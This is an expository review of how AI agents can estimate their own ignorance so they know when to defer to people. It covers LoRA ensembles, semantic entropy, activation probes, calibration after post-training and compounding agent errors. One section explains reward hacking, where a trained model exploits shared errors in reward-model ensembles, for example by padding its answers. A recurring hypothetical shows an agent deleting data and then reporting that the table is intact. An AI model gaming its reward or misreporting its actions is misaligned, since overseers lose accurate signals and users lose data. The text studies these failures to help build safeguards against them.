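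Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, ran a similar experiment with five adapters for Mistral-7B. At rank 8, each adapter has 3,407,872 trainable parameters, about 0.05 per cent of the model. On CommonsenseQA, the adapters became overconfident after a few passes through the data, but they were overconfident in different answers, so the ensemble's loss rose much less than a single adapter's. On MMLU, the ensemble did not differ significantly from a single adapter, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets.

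They also measured disagreement directly, using mutual information. When they gave the CommonsenseQA ensemble STEM questions, disagreement increased more on wrong answers than on right ones as training continued past its best point, which is encouraging for using disagreement to trigger deferral. But at the best point, many wrong answers had high entropy and little disagreement, which means the adapters were unsure in the same way.

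Some of this shared doubt is epistemic, because a more capable model could remove it, although Balabanov and Linander would count it as aleatoric. One of their examples is the square root of 123,456,789, which has a definite answer that a language model may be unable to compute. An agent has good reason to defer on such a question even though its adapters agree.

Mühlematter and colleagues report the strongest results for LoRA ensembles. They used 16 members for CIFAR-100 and HAM10000 (about 10,000 images of skin lesions) and four for iNaturalist (675,170 images of 5,089 species). Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

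| Dataset | One fully fine-tuned network | One LoRA network | Fully fine-tuned ensemble | LoRA ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6%, 0.145 | 79.6%, 0.014 | 79.8%, 0.100 | 82.5%, 0.035 |
| HAM10000 | 84.1%, 0.139 | 83.2%, 0.085 | 85.8%, 0.105 | 88.0%, 0.037 |
| iNaturalist | 42.6%, 0.293 | 47.7%, 0.096 | 49.6%, 0.199 | 49.3%, 0.045 |

The LoRA ensemble was better calibrated than the fully fine-tuned ensemble on all three datasets, and more accurate on two. But a single LoRA network also had a lower expected calibration error than the fully fine-tuned ensemble on all three, and on CIFAR-100 its error was lower than the LoRA ensemble's too. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from training fewer parameters, and that part isn't evidence that the members' disagreement is informative.

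The same is true of detecting unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.764 for one fully fine-tuned network, 0.859 for one LoRA network and 0.899 for the LoRA ensemble. Images were scored by the confidence of the prediction, so this test didn't measure disagreement either.

### How much disagreement shared training removes

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training. They trained small language models, saved each one at several points, and continued training from each point with the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the spread between the original and the continuation with the spread between two models that had different starting weights and data orders throughout. Their fitted law is

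share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

If two models share the first half of their training, the loss is about 63 per cent (0.857 × 0.5^0.445). If they share 90 per cent, it is about 82 per cent. Sharing training saves less computation than one might expect, because each model still has to complete the rest separately.

| Shared fraction of training | Spread lost, from the fitted law | Training computation saved for a pair |
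|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 34% | 6% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest branch in the experiment came after 62.5 per cent of training. The law also rests on only 20 measurements, from five model sizes and four branch points. The models had 2.65 million to 170 million parameters and predicted text one byte at a time.

The law must fail when the models share nearly all their training. It predicts that complete sharing removes 86 per cent of their disagreement, but the models would then be identical and the loss would be 100 per cent. Fine-tuning is usually a small part of a frontier model's total training, so a LoRA ensemble of such a model would fall in this range, where the loss has not been measured. However, larger models kept more of their disagreement. At the latest branch point, the share retained on held-out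 web text rose from 25 per cent for models with 2.65 million parameters to 38 per cent for those with 170 million. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than that, and nobody knows whether the trend continues.

LoRA reduced spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models after 62.5 per cent of training and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint. In the largest model, the full-parameter branch had 38 per cent of the spread between independent models, and the LoRA pairs had 10 to 18 per cent, depending on rank.

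The LoRA pairs were also worse at predicting text, with a higher loss even after pooling than a single full-parameter continuation. They had more left to learn but disagreed less, so a developer who read low disagreement as a sign of knowledge would be misled here. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the adapters started with a fresh optimizer and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tuned the adapters' learning rate only on the smallest model.

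### Training members to disagree

Developers could try to restore the missing disagreement by penalizing each ensemble member for agreeing with the others (a diversity penalty). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by rewarding the later branch for disagreeing with the original model. The table gives their results, in bits per byte, for a model with 2.76 million parameters.

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
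|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branch with strong penalty | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The penalty nearly tripled the spread between the members' predictions, but the pooled prediction hardly improved because the members got worse. Across four model sizes, the increase in member loss cancelled between 93 and 106 per cent of the added spread. Independent models disagreed more without any loss of quality. A penalty can therefore raise an uncertainty score without revealing much of what the model already didn't know, because most of the new disagreement comes from making the members worse.

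Training settings can also change how much ensemble members disagree, even without an explicit penalty. *POETS* (2026) uses an ensemble of LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B to search for high-reward answers. The members share most of their weights and could become too similar, a risk the paper addresses by giving the adapters their own learning rate. In the best run, disagreement almost reached its maximum after 5 per cent of training and then slowly declined. So disagreement between adapters isn't always small, but its size depends partly on the learning rate, which isn't directly connected to what the model knows.

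### Reward models and errors from pretraining

Reward models provide a more direct test of whether independent pretraining matters. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble should make reward hacking harder, because a bad answer has to get high scores from several reward models at once.

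*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that used different random seeds in pretraining with ensembles that used different seeds only in fine-tuning. Both outperformed single reward models, but the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalized better. Separate pretraining therefore gave the members useful variety that separate fine-tuning did not.

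But these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes harmless shared errors from exploitable ones. An error that adds two points to every answer to a question is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking. But if every reward model adds two points only to long answers, the average score for those answers is also two points too high, and a language model can gain reward by padding.

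*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) includes a formula that shows why adding members can't solve this. Suppose m members are equally accurate and every pair has errors with correlation η. They are then worth only

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two. With a correlation of 0.9, five are worth about 1.1. A hundred cheap adapters could thus provide less information than two or three models with separate pretraining.

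### Why the results seem to conflict

Mühlematter and colleagues found that the members of a LoRA ensemble were more diverse than those of a standard ensemble, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that they were much less diverse. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Mühlematter and colleagues used fully fine-tuned networks that all started from the same pretrained network, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used models that were pretrained separately. The members of a LoRA ensemble could disagree with each other more than the fully fine-tuned networks do and still far less than the separately pretrained models do.

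This doesn't explain everything, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found less spread in LoRA pairs than in full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint. Mühlematter and colleagues found the opposite on skin lesions, where LoRA members chose different labels more often than fully fine-tuned ones. The tasks may explain the difference, since the skin-lesion adapters had to learn a new classification task, while the adapters in the other study continued to learn from the same kind of text. The studies also measured diversity differently, and the learning rate may matter, as it did in *POETS*.

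Less disagreement also doesn't necessarily make an ensemble worse at signalling when to defer, since a developer can lower the threshold as long as the smaller scores still rank cases correctly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well disagreement predicted a model's ignorance of individual tokens, which they estimated from a stronger model's predictions. For the largest Delphi models, disagreement explained about 35 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 per cent for a single model's entropy. They did not test LoRA ensembles this way, so it is still unclear how well disagreement predicts ignorance when the members share their pretraining.

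The answer probably depends on where the model's ignorance comes from. Suppose the bicycle shop fine-tunes five adapters on records of past database work, and the records don't show whether staff want a backup before a small migration. Different adapters could learn different habits from the same records, so their disagreement might reveal this uncertainty about the fine-tuned task and prompt the agent to ask. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding by Gan and Isola that small changes to a pretrained model's weights can produce specialists whose strengths diverge more as models grow, which gives some reason for optimism here.

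Suppose that during pretraining the model learned that a database tool's "sync" option only adds missing columns, when it also deletes extra ones. If the shop's records never mention this option, nothing in fine-tuning corrects the mistake. The adapters all start with the same error and may well keep it, so the agent could delete the columns without the adapters disagreeing.

The Bayesian interpretation has the same limit. Balabanov and Linander begin with a normal distribution centred on the pretrained weights, then update it on the fine-tuning data. The resulting distribution describes the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning one pretrained model. It excludes other models that the same pretraining could have produced, which might include the kind of rival accounts that make Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious.

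A developer could compromise by training a few adapters on each of two or three separately pretrained models, such as open models from different companies. Disagreement between adapters on the same model would mostly reflect the fine-tuned task. Disagreement between the base models could also expose some pretraining errors, but not all of them, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

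## Do a model's probabilities and activations show what it does not know?

A single model's probabilities and activations show much of what it doesn't know, at least on questions like those the developer has tested. They also take much less compute to use than separately pretrained models. But scores fitted to one kind of task often work less well on another, and comparing a model's answers to the same question can't reveal an error it makes every time. Training for reward can also make its probabilities overconfident. Most of the evidence comes from short answers to questions, and the largest models in these tests have about 70 billion parameters.

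### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 40 per cent, "It's Paris" 30 per cent and "The capital of France is Paris" 25 per cent. All three answers name the same city, so their combined probability is 95 per cent, even though no single wording gets more than 40 per cent.

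Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has its own letter. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) still found that T5, a Google language model, was poorly calibrated on question answering despite its high accuracy. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found the largest ones well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions with answers.

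But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This matters for an agent that has thought of three commands, all harmful. Its probability for each command is relative to the others, so a high probability may only mean that one command looks better than the other two.

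Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model a question and an answer it had given, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50 per cent were much more likely to be right than the rest. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, so a model's own errors may be among the hardest for it to recognize.

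### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to compare answers by meaning rather than wording. In the procedure described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), the developer samples about ten answers to the same question and uses another language model to group those that imply each other. If p is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups.

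Suppose the bicycle shop's agent has to say what a database tool's "sync" option does to a table, and it gives ten answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| It only adds missing columns | 6 | 0.442 bits |
| It also deletes extra columns | 3 | 0.521 bits |
| It asks before it deletes anything | 1 | 0.332 bits |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers had the same meaning but different wordings, it would be 0, while an entropy calculated from the exact wordings would be 3.3 bits.

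A model can have a semantic entropy of 0 and still be wrong, because all ten answers may repeat a mistake from pretraining, just as every adapter in a LoRA ensemble may inherit it. Ten answers are also too few to reliably detect a small chance of a different answer. A model that would answer differently 10 per cent of the time still gives ten matching answers in about 35 per cent of cases, so semantic entropy is a poor basis for a trigger that must respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing data.

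Semantic entropy can also be high because a question has many correct answers, so a high value doesn't prove ignorance. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 may give ten different answers, all correct.

Sampling also takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer, according to Kossen and colleagues. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian estimator that needs 41 per cent fewer samples on average for the same performance, but the model still has to answer each question several times.

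### How to train a probe

A probe can estimate uncertainty from one run of the model. The developer runs the model on many questions, records its activations at one layer and one token as a vector h, and gives each question a label of 0 or 1. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that best predict the labels through

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the developer tests the probe on questions it wasn't trained on, usually by AUROC.

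Kossen and colleagues labelled each question by whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers was high or low. Their probes predicted this label from the model's activations with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, layer and questions. The probes worked almost as well on activations from the last token of the question, so an agent could use one to decide whether to ask for help before it writes any of its answer.

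Some of the highest probe scores come from a dataset of biomedical questions, many of which are yes/no questions. These tend to have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible, so a probe can do well just by recognizing them.

A better test changes what the model knows while keeping the question fixed. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-2-7B rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its semantic entropy fell by about 73 per cent. The probe's estimates also fell, although it was trained only on questions without passages. Uncertainty estimates should likewise fall when an agent opens a file whose contents it was unsure about.

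### The label decides what a probe measures

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, a prediction they called P(IK), for "probability that I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then fine-tuned the whole model along with an added output, so this isn't strictly a probe, but it is an example of training on correctness labels.

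Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model's confidence to label a smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it doesn't know the country (epistemic), or how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable (aleatoric). If a much larger model is nearly certain of the next word, the smaller model's uncertainty is probably epistemic. If the larger model is also unsure, they treat the uncertainty as aleatoric.

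These labels can disagree about the same case:

| Case | Are the model's answers wrong? | Do its answers differ in meaning? | Is a larger model more certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always gives the same wrong account of "sync" | Yes | No | No label, because the smaller model isn't unsure |
| It names a composite number | No | Yes | No |
| It guesses a date that the larger model knows | Usually | Yes | Yes |
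| It guesses a date that neither model knows | Usually | Yes | No |

Only correctness labels cover the consistent mistake about "sync", which is the most dangerous case for an agent. But they require someone to know the right answers. The probe can also detect a confident mistake only if its activations differ from those behind confident correct answers. Semantic entropy needs no answer key, so developers can label as many questions as they have the compute to sample answers for. The larger model's confidence comes closest to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but it misses anything neither model knows.

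Ahdritz and colleagues selected words in new Wikipedia articles where LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, then trained probes on its activations to predict whether LLaMA 65B was almost certain or about as unsure as LLaMA 7B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's own entropy. So the activations contained information about the kind of uncertainty, and the entropy did not.

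The test was easier than real use, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out the cases in between and balanced the two classes. When they included those cases, accuracy dropped from about 85 to about 75 per cent. A more basic problem is that a frontier developer may have no larger model to provide the labels. Once a larger model exists, the developer will probably want a probe for that model instead.

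Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. They gave the model an earlier copy of the text containing one of its own candidate words as a hint, then checked whether it repeated that word. A model that lacks a fact should be more likely to copy the hint than a model choosing among many good continuations. The AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, and the method failed on the Pythia models, so it is hard to rely on for a new model.

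### Do probes work on new tasks?

A general agent will meet tasks that its probe's training questions didn't cover. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on other tasks. The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Trained only on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
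| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories and code. Training on more tasks improved results even on the school maths problems, which were in neither training set. The result on those problems, 0.752, was still well below the results on tasks the model had trained on.

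Calibration transferred less well than ranking. After training on trivia, the model gave low P(IK) scores to nearly all story completions, whether or not it could do them. The mean squared error of these scores was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50 per cent would give. An agent that used a threshold chosen on trivia would therefore defer on almost every story. On the school maths problems, training on a wider range of tasks turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

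On the three new tasks where Kadavath and colleagues compared model sizes, the AUROC generally rose as the models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. But some of the signal may reflect how hard a question is for any model. When they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. If a score mostly measures general difficulty, a model that uses it to decide when to defer may send a mentor questions that the mentor is also likely to get wrong.

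The labels used to train a probe also affect how well it works on new question sets. On question sets like those in the training data, Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness labels. On new question sets, the semantic entropy probes did better for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC on average. One likely explanation is that correctness probes learn which topics the model is bad at, and those topics differ between datasets. Whether a model's answers will vary is more a property of the model, so its activations may encode this similarly across datasets.

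This advantage is only modest evidence about agents, because all four question sets asked for facts. Ahdritz and colleagues tested a larger change by applying their probe, trained on Wikipedia, to other kinds of text. With LLaMA 7B and 65B, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.79 on code. With Pythia 1.4B and 12B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on code. So the LLaMA probe learned something general about uncertainty, but a developer can't assume that every model's probe will.

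### Are probes better than simpler scores?

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) compared probes with simpler scores on four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the multiple-choice probes on nearly 100,000 labelled examples. For trivia, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and the probe read the activations as it did so. The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

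| Model | Multiple choice: token probability | Multiple choice: probe | Trivia: semantic entropy | Trivia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.896 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.813 | 0.871 |

On multiple-choice questions, the probe was much better than token probability for Qwen3-8B, slightly better for SmolLM3-3B, and almost no better for the other two models. Dakhmouche and colleagues also developed a Bayesian version that predicts each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, but it raised the best AUROC by less than 0.001 for each model. As with the detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the activations seem to matter more than how sophisticated the method is.

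On trivia, the probes beat semantic entropy for all four models. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers beat probes on new question sets. The studies used different models and probes, but the results are compatible if correctness labels help most when the questions resemble the training examples. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on training examples, so a change of task should affect it less.

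Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers more to measure. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded several kinds of uncertainty at every token of these steps, both about the next token and about the eventual answer. They summarized each kind by its averages in the early, middle and late parts of the text, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer would be right.

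On school maths problems, the AUROC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. For the best model, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.80, so a trigger could interrupt some mistakes before the model finished. On short logic puzzles, however, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 and was barely above chance for two of the models.

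One of these measures, designed to capture epistemic uncertainty, estimates how much a token's probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. It predicted wrong answers slightly less well than entropy did, so a measure that better represents ignorance isn't necessarily better at predicting errors. Grünefeld and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset. They left out responses that never reached an answer, though an agent's overseer would want to know about those too. These made up about 10 per cent of responses for two of the models.

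### Single-model signals and ensemble disagreement

Developers wouldn't need ensembles if one model's activations showed everything it doesn't know. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well disagreement, entropy and a probe each predict ignorance of individual tokens. The table gives R² for the largest models in each family. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

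| Family | Largest size | Ensemble spread | Entropy of one model | Probe on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread did best in all four families. Entropy did better than spread on Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' own character-level models, but the ones tested have at most about 50 million parameters. For larger models, this is good evidence that disagreement contains information about ignorance that entropy doesn't.

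The probe's results are weaker evidence against probes in general. It was trained on only 1,152 tokens in each of these families, about one-ninetieth as many examples as Dakhmouche and colleagues used, and it had to fit a weight for every activation, while spread and entropy needed only a slope and a constant. R² also penalizes errors that need not affect a trigger. A probe that predicts 11, 12 and 13 when the true values are 1, 2 and 3 ranks them perfectly but has an R² of −149.

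Ahdritz and colleagues' high AUROCs are compatible with these results because their probe only had to separate two distinct groups of uncertain tokens, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' probe had to predict the amount of ignorance for all kinds of tokens. To find out which signal is better for deference, researchers would have to train the probe on much more data and compare how well each score ranks actual errors.

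### What post-training does to the signals

Deployed models go through post-training, which changes their probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured the effect in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers agree, confidence is 70 per cent. They then compared this confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

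Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated on trivia and maths when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. This calibration is surprising because pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token, not to estimate how often its answers are right.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by arguing that pretraining corrects errors that are easy to fix. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. It could multiply the probability of every answer in its largest group by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3. Its confidence would then be 60 per cent, and its average loss would fall by about 0.02 nats per question. Pretraining should find this improvement if the model can learn to make it. To make it,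 the model must predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

They tested this condition by training small LoRA adapters to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. When the adapters predicted it well, the model tended to be well calibrated. Developers can run this test without correct answers, which could help in areas where nobody has collected them.

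Reinforcement learning removes the training pressure toward calibration because it rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities. Many of the instruction-tuned models tested were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Post-training therefore doesn't always harm calibration, and the effect depends on what the training rewards.

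Writing out intermediate steps also disrupted calibration on maths, even in base models, which became underconfident. On school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. The explanation for calibration no longer applies here because the model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

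That kind of underconfidence matters less if an agent acts on a single attempt. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. A confidence of 60 per cent is too low for the most common answer, but it is the chance that any one attempt is right. The agent should therefore defer more readily when it acts on one attempt than when it uses the most common answer from many.

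Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because it makes a model abstain too rarely. Suppose a developer has a model decline any question on which its confidence is below 80 per cent. The model declines a group of questions on which it is 60 per cent confident and would be right 60 per cent of the time. If post-training raises its confidence on them to 90 per cent without making it more accurate, it will answer them all and get 40 per cent wrong.

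Developers can sometimes repair poor calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so that a 99 per cent probability on a yes/no question becomes about 86 per cent. It doesn't change how such questions rank by probability. Kadavath and colleagues also warned in 2022 that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature can't fix. Their warning is more relevant now, because developers train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

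Semantic entropy can have the same problem. If training for reward makes an agent favour its most common answer, its ten answers about "sync", which were split six, three and one, could all become the same. The semantic entropy would then fall from 1.3 bits to 0, even though the agent had learned nothing about the option.

The activations may still contain information that the probabilities have lost. Dakhmouche and colleagues studied four post-trained models, including Qwen3-8B, whose probe did much better than its token probability. The study didn't compare Qwen3-8B with its base version, so post-training may not have caused the gap. Post-training also changes the activations, so a developer should test the probe again, and probably retrain it, after each round.

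## How do an agent's own mistakes lead to more mistakes?

An agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes because they change the situation it faces next and stay in the history that the model reads before every later step. In most of the tests described so far, the model answered each question separately, so a wrong answer couldn't affect the next question. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent believes that "sync" only adds missing columns. It runs the command, which deletes the column of customers' phone numbers, and notes that the table is intact. It then builds a delivery list from the table and sends the list to a courier, steps that would be reasonable if the note were true.

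Self-induced distribution shift occurs when an agent's own earlier actions take it into unfamiliar states. There is good evidence that an agent's errors lead to more errors, but little evidence that a detector would flag the resulting states as unfamiliar.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The idea that an agent's mistakes lead to more mistakes comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that standard training assumes test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An imitator breaks this assumption because its actions influence its later inputs. For example, a program that learns to drive from a skilled driver sees mostly the middle of the road. If it drifts onto the grass, it has no examples to follow and may drift further.

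Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would also reach. The task has T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the imitator somewhere so strange that every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

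which grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a general bound of εT² and cite examples where the cost really does grow quadratically.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 20, the general bound is 0.4 mistakes per run, and the sum above gives 0.21. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be εT, or 0.02. The chance that a run contains any mistake is about 2 per cent either way, but with compounding the agent keeps making mistakes after the first one, which raises the total.

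Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then it drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, including those on the grass. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to T. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

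After this training, ε is the error rate in situations that the imitator itself reaches, so it still applies after the first mistake. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεT. If u is 1 and ε is still 0.001, the example gives 0.02 again. But ε may be higher, because the imitator now has to learn the right response to many more situations.

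The improvement also depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A driver can steer back onto the road in a few steps, so u is small. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. Deleting the only copy of the phone numbers is one such mistake. Training an agent on its own states can teach it to notice the deletion and warn someone, but not to recover the numbers.

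Later theory is less pessimistic about learning from demonstrations alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies imitators trained with log loss, the loss that developers also use to pretrain language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's and the expert's distributions over whole runs differ, with probability 1 − δ, by at most

2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

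Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include the expert's, and n is the number of demonstrated runs. The difference is squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.04, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which assumes a fixed error rate per step, because longer demonstrations contain more examples and can lower that rate. But the expert's demonstrations still don't include recoveries from mistakes that only the imitator makes.

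### Independent errors, recovery and repetition

In a simpler calculation, errors are independent and cannot be repaired. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time then completes 100 steps without a mistake in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of runs. Its success rate falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent per step, it falls to half after 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

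Language-model agents may do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. A failed command usually prints an error message, and the agent can try something else. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most set-ups eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at remembering details and preparing for later stages when no error message prompted them. The "sync" command prints no error because it works as designed.

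Agents may also do worse than the calculation suggests if one mistake makes the next more likely. This can happen even when the first mistake has no effect on the world, because a language model tends to continue the patterns in the text in its context.

### The running-total experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and −28.

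All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, which has 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would have done so in only 14 per cent of them.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was wrong, so a single mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. The models may have gotten worse because the conversation was longer or because it contained their mistakes.

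To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They describe this further fall as sharp but show its size only in graphs.

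Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate as their history contained more errors, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. One possible reason is that models learn from examples in the prompt, so wrong totals in the history may lead them to produce more wrong totals.

Reasoning removed the effect in one model family, Qwen3. With thinking switched on, these models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helps. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their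 earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers may be easier in this task than in an agent's work. The model can disregard its old totals because every word and number is still in the conversation, while the shop's agent has to take its old commands into account because they changed the database.

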